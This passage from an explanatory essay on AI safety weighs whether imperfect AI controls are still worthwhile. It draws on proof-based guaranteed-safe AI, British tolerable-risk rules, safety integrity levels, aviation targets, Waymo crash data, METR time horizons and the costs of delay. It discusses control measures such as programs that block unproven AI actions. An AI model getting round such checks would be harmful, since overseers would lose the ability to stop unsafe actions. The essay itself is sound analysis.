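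Feakins and colleagues object more fundamentally that AI developers usually start their safety cases with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing unacceptable. In aviation, engineers develop the safety case alongside the design, and an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Feakins and colleagues would want an AI safety case to cover choices such as what to leave out of the training data. A case written at the end risks becoming what engineers call paper safety, a document used to approve a decision already made.

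### Proof relative to a world model

A more ambitious proposal would replace much of this judgement with proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
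- A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification, if the world model is right.

The proof can bound a probability instead of establishing a certainty, so the world model can include chance. The proof also doesn't have to analyse the network that produces the outputs. A trusted program can require a proof for each proposed action and block any action without one. This matters because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, formal methods can verify small neural networks but not ones of the size in question, which also lack formal specifications.

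For the shop, the world model could describe the order database, every payment route and the ways staff can change a setting. The specification could require that no customer ever gets back more than they paid. A proof would then cover every message and every sequence of refunds, including the five refunds of $180 that a limit on single payments allows. It would also have exposed the gift-card route, provided the world model included it.

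Critics focus on that proviso. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has models of biology or human behaviour precise enough to prove that an action is harmless, or the measurements such models would need. Bloomfield and Rushby, like Chambers, see the same difficulty with cars, where a guard is only as reliable as the learned model of the road it depends on. A checked proof nearly eliminates mistakes in reasoning, but $P(\text{flawed})$ in the formula of Ord and colleagues still includes the chance that the world model is wrong.

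Supporters can reply that a written world model at least gives critics something specific to criticize, and that many useful tasks need only a small one. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to developing the approach through a programme that Dalrymple designed. The proofs already available for language-model systems concern software, such as Qin and colleagues' deterministic server and the game scripts of Li, Rahili and Zhao. In both cases, people could state the rules exactly because people had written them. The shop's payment system also follows rules that people wrote, but whether the customer's lamp really arrived broken is a fact outside that system.

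## How much reliability is enough

The fourth premise of the argument against control, that only a complete guarantee is meaningful, is a judgement about how much harm people should accept. Engineers and regulators have made such judgements for decades, and the basic calculation is a division:

$$\text{tolerable failure rate per use} = \frac{\text{tolerable harm per year}}{\text{uses per year} \times \text{harm per failure}}$$

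The fourth premise sets the tolerable harm at zero, so the tolerable rate is zero for every system, whether it drafts emails or runs a chemical plant. With any other value, the answer depends on the use. Here are three invented cases:

| System | Uses per year | Harm per failure | Tolerable harm per year | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool whose drafts staff always read | 1 million | $2 of staff time | $100,000 | 1 in 20 |
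| Refund assistant | 36.5 million | $50 | $365,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Plant controller that makes one decision a minute | 525,600 | 50 deaths | 0.01 deaths | 1 in 2.6 billion |

The shop can accept 20 wrong refunds a day because they cost it one cent per request. The plant's figure of 0.01 deaths a year corresponds to one accident with 50 deaths every 5,000 years, a limit British regulators use.

Dai and colleagues worry about rare failures that cause most of the harm, and the formula can account for these too. If the shop had no $200 limit and one wrong refund in 1,000 was for $100,000, the average harm per failure would rise from $50 to about $150, and the tolerable failure rate would fall to 1 in 15,000.

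Being able to undo a failure has the opposite effect. If the shop holds each refund for a day and cancels 90% of the wrong ones in that time, the average loss falls to $5 and the tolerable rate rises to 1 in 500.

How quickly staff detect errors can matter even more. Suppose a faulty update makes 5% of refunds wrong, at a cost of $250,000 a day. If staff notice within an hour, the update costs about $10,400, and the shop could afford 35 such updates a year. If they take a month, a single update costs $7.5 million, which is as much as the shop can tolerate losing in 20 years.

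Scale matters most when the tolerable harm doesn't grow with use. If 1,000 plants install the same controller and each one just meets its limit, the country should expect one accident every five years, with 50 deaths each time. Keeping the national rate at one such accident in 5,000 years would require a failure rate of 1 in 2.6 trillion decisions.

### Tolerable risks

The limit for the plant comes from *Reducing risks, protecting people*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety. It divides risks into three regions. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 a year is "broadly acceptable". HSE puts a person's background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

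Risks between these limits are tolerable only if the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit while still looking for ways to reduce it. The operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten.

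Suppose a new sensor would prevent 80% of the plant's expected 0.01 deaths a year, and society values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is worth £16,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending up to that amount, but with a factor of ten the plant would have to install the sensor even if it cost nearly £160,000 a year.

HSE applies a separate limit to accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it is higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which government ministers had judged barely tolerable after improvements. Because the limit comes from a political decision about one place, HSE warns that it may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

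So British regulators reject the fourth premise, but they also don't let an operator stop improving reliability once it meets a numerical target. If the shop handled something dangerous, it would still have to add a cheap check that made failures rarer, even if it already met its target of 1 in 5,000.

### Reliability of the barrier

A plant can get some of its safety from protective functions outside the controller, such as a valve that shuts off the flow when pressure gets too high. The standard IEC 61508 sets safety integrity levels (SILs) for these functions. A level corresponds to the chance that the function fails when needed if it operates only occasionally, or to a rate of dangerous failures per hour if it is in constant use.

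| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

If the controller causes dangerous pressure once every ten years, a SIL 2 valve that fails once in 500 demands keeps the accident rate at one in 5,000 years. The controller can then make one dangerous decision in 5.3 million, instead of the one in 2.6 billion required without the valve. With a SIL 3 valve that fails once in 5,000 demands, the controller could make one dangerous decision a year, or about one in 526,000, for the same accident rate.

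The valve relaxes the requirement on the controller by a factor of 500 or 5,000, as long as no single cause disables both. To qualify for its SIL, the valve must also meet the standard's rules on careful development.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the best-known strict target. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) quotes guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed $10^{-9}$ per flight hour.

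Regulators derived this number from the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once every million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. For new designs, regulators therefore aimed for no more than one such accident caused by systems in ten million flight hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. They then assumed, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing $10^{-7}$ by 100 gives a limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each failure.

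The figure of 100 was an arbitrary round number, and the target started from the level of safety that passengers already accepted. The target still allows some accidents. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour allows five accidents a year from system faults.

In addition to the target, the same FAA regulation requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) makes an exception for equipment such as emergency lighting. Evacuations happen for too many different reasons for anyone to calculate the probability of the relevant failures, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

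A developer of an AI system can't simply adopt $10^{-9}$ per hour. That would be far too strict for the refund assistant, and it might be too lax for a system that could kill a million people. A single copy of such a system running all year would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of causing the disaster, and a thousand copies would have a chance of almost 1 in 100.

### As good as a human driver

Another standard compares the machine with the person it replaces. This avoids choosing an absolute number, and driverless cars have produced enough data to test it. By the end of June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. It compared its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

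| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

(The other figures follow from the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which Waymo publishes.) The difference is far too large to be due to chance. There were only three serious crashes, but the usual 95% interval for a count of three still gives a reduction of between about 85% and 99%.

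The data can't yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The cars have now driven close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but at the death rate used there, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

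The comparison has other limits. It covers surface streets but not motorways, in cities with hardly any snow. It combines years of software versions, so it doesn't show how safe the latest one is. Waymo did the analysis itself, though it used public crash reports and methods published in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo also had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, but it made no such correction for serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

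The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that the cars are safer than a careful driver. An insurance study of 25 million miles suggests that the age of the human-driven cars makes little difference. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than those for recent models.

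The shop can use the same standard by giving experienced staff a sample of past requests and comparing their mistakes with the assistant's. If the staff wrongly approve one refund in 200, an assistant that does so once in 5,000 is a clear improvement. But the shop also needs to compare the sizes of the mistakes, because the assistant might refund $900 for an $80 lamp, which a clerk is unlikely to do.

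### What averages leave out

An average can meet any of these standards while a few people bear most of the risk. In an example from HSE, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain in the late 1990s, which is below the limit for a broadly acceptable risk. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, so their tenants, often young people, faced a higher risk. HSE enforced the law against those landlords instead of relying on the national average.

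In Waymo's figures, injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so the cars did not protect their passengers at other people's expense. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco but by 65% in Los Angeles. The reduction was also smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48%.

A comparison of averages also leaves out the risk that many copies of a machine fail together. Suppose human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year in separate crashes. A driverless fleet replaces them, and its only deadly risk is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a faulty update kills 10,000 people in a day. The expected number of deaths is still 100 a year, but a disaster with more than 50 deaths is 50 times as likely as HSE's limit for industrial sites allows.

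The company can reduce this risk by installing each update on a thousandth of its cars first. If the fault appears quickly, about ten people die instead of 10,000. Testing on a few cars first doesn't help with a fault that appears only on a certain date or in the first snow, because by then every car has the update. Copies of a language model share weaknesses in the same way.

People also judge risks by more than the number of deaths. Brightmine's *R2P2*, a summary of HSE's document, lists control, choice and trust among the things that affect how serious a risk seems. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. HSE's limits allow for choice to a lesser degree, since they are ten times stricter for the public than for workers. Driverless taxis put pedestrians at risk without their choosing it, as well as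 the passengers who choose to ride.

Someone who dislikes an imposed risk may reasonably doubt that the company imposing it has measured it honestly, or object that other people receive the benefit. But a stricter standard for machines also means that people keep dying in crashes that a machine safer than a human driver would have prevented.

### Rules and thresholds for AI

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, leaves providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to propose and defend their own reliability figures. Article 9 requires them to reduce risks until they can judge the residual risk acceptable, and to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which they must declare in the instructions for use.

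The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, takes a similar approach to large-scale harms. Developers who sign it must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They also explain why they consider a given tier acceptable and allow a safety margin.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) noted that the companies had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They had mostly defined their thresholds by capabilities, and it was unclear whether these kept the risk acceptable. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described capability thresholds as the usual method, in contrast to the numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

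Developers also compare risks with different baselines. Some consider how much a new model adds to existing risk. This is sensible for a single release, but the baseline can rise over successive releases. If ten releases each add 10% to the risk left by the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small while the total risk grows to 2.6 times its original level.

Numerical limits from other industries can give very different answers for a catastrophe, so they would not settle how much reliability is enough. Take a disaster that would kill one million people in a country of 70 million, with everyone equally exposed. If its probability were 1 in 14,000 a year, each person's annual risk of dying in it would be about one in a million, which HSE calls broadly acceptable. But HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill 50 people. If that limit were tightened in proportion to the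 number of deaths, the disaster would be intolerable at any probability above one in 100 million a year. This second limit is about 7,000 times stricter, and it seems closer to what most people would want, since few would accept a 1 in 14,000 chance each year of losing a million people just because each person's share of the risk was small.

Even with an agreed limit, a developer would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. ONR acknowledges that there is little experience of rare nuclear disasters and that their risks are hard to quantify. It doesn't use numerical risk estimates for deliberate attacks on nuclear sites, because an intelligent adversary plans around the defences. Instead, it considers the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and how much harm an attack could do.

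The FAA's treatment of emergency lighting suggests requiring specific safeguards instead when nobody can calculate a failure rate. For an AI agent, these might include having no connection to a dangerous tool, or a separate program that blocks certain actions. But AI developers don't have the decades of accidents that aviation can use to learn which features work.

### Why longer tasks don't settle it

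Discussions of whether AI is ready for important work often cite the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons on METR's mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. This is rapid progress, but a 50% success rate would be too low for an assistant that handles a shop's refunds, for example.

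METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of a task, and reads off the point where it crosses 50%. Such a curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve. For a horizon of 27 hours, two plausible values of $\beta$ give these task lengths:

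| Required success rate | Task length if $\beta = 1$ | Task length if $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.6 minutes | 17 seconds |

Nobody can measure the last two rows with current tests, so those rows only illustrate how quickly the length shrinks. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. The share of broken or wrongly marked tasks would have to be far below 1%, or a model that did everything right would appear to miss the target. METR also notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly when mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

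A model with a 50% success rate can also be consistent on individual tasks, always succeeding on some and always failing on others. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who could recognise the first third in advance could safely delegate much more than the 50% figure implies.

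The horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

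Results also vary with the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google were 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores. The exact ratios are uncertain because they come from one commentator's comparison of different kinds of data, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

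Even a perfectly measured 99.9% time horizon would supply only one part of the calculation, the failure rate for a certain kind of task. It would not give the harm per failure. When an agent fails a programming task, it counts as one failure whether the agent hands in code that doesn't run, which wastes an hour of its user's time, or deletes the company's database.

### What waiting costs

Strict limits can cause deaths by delaying safer technology. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years until they are much safer. If human drivers killed 40,000 people a year and cars that were 10% safer could replace them all now, waiting ten years for better cars would lead to 4,000 avoidable deaths a year, or 40,000 in total. Nobody could replace every car at once, but the same reasoning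 applies to a smaller share. ONR applies it to nuclear sites, where a small reduction in risk now can be better than a large one years later.

The reasoning works for cars because crashes happen one at a time and their number is known. If the cars turn out worse than expected, the company can take them off the road after a limited number of deaths. The reasoning also assumes that an early release doesn't delay the better cars, for example by causing a scandal that leads to a ban.

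The case for strict limits is strongest when these conditions fail. Suppose that releasing a powerful AI system a year early would save 1,000 lives but might cause a disaster that killed ten million people. On expected deaths alone, the early release is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of the disaster. If experts' estimates of that added chance range from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million, we can't tell from the calculation whether to release the system early, and nobody can release it just to find out.

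The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recognises weaknesses in both fixed risk limits and cost-benefit analysis. Fixed limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend too much on them. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, and does not account for the view that some hazards are wrong to impose whatever the benefits. HSE therefore uses a fixed limit for the highest risks and weighs costs against benefits below it.

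The fourth premise is false for the drafting tool and the refund assistant, because their operators can set a tolerable failure rate, measure the actual rate and pay for the failures. The premise is also too strict for the disaster that could kill ten million people, since a small enough probability would be acceptable. But if nobody can show that the probability is below 1 in 10,000, the practical options are much the same as if the premise were true. The developer can either make the harmful action impossible by other means or not release the system.
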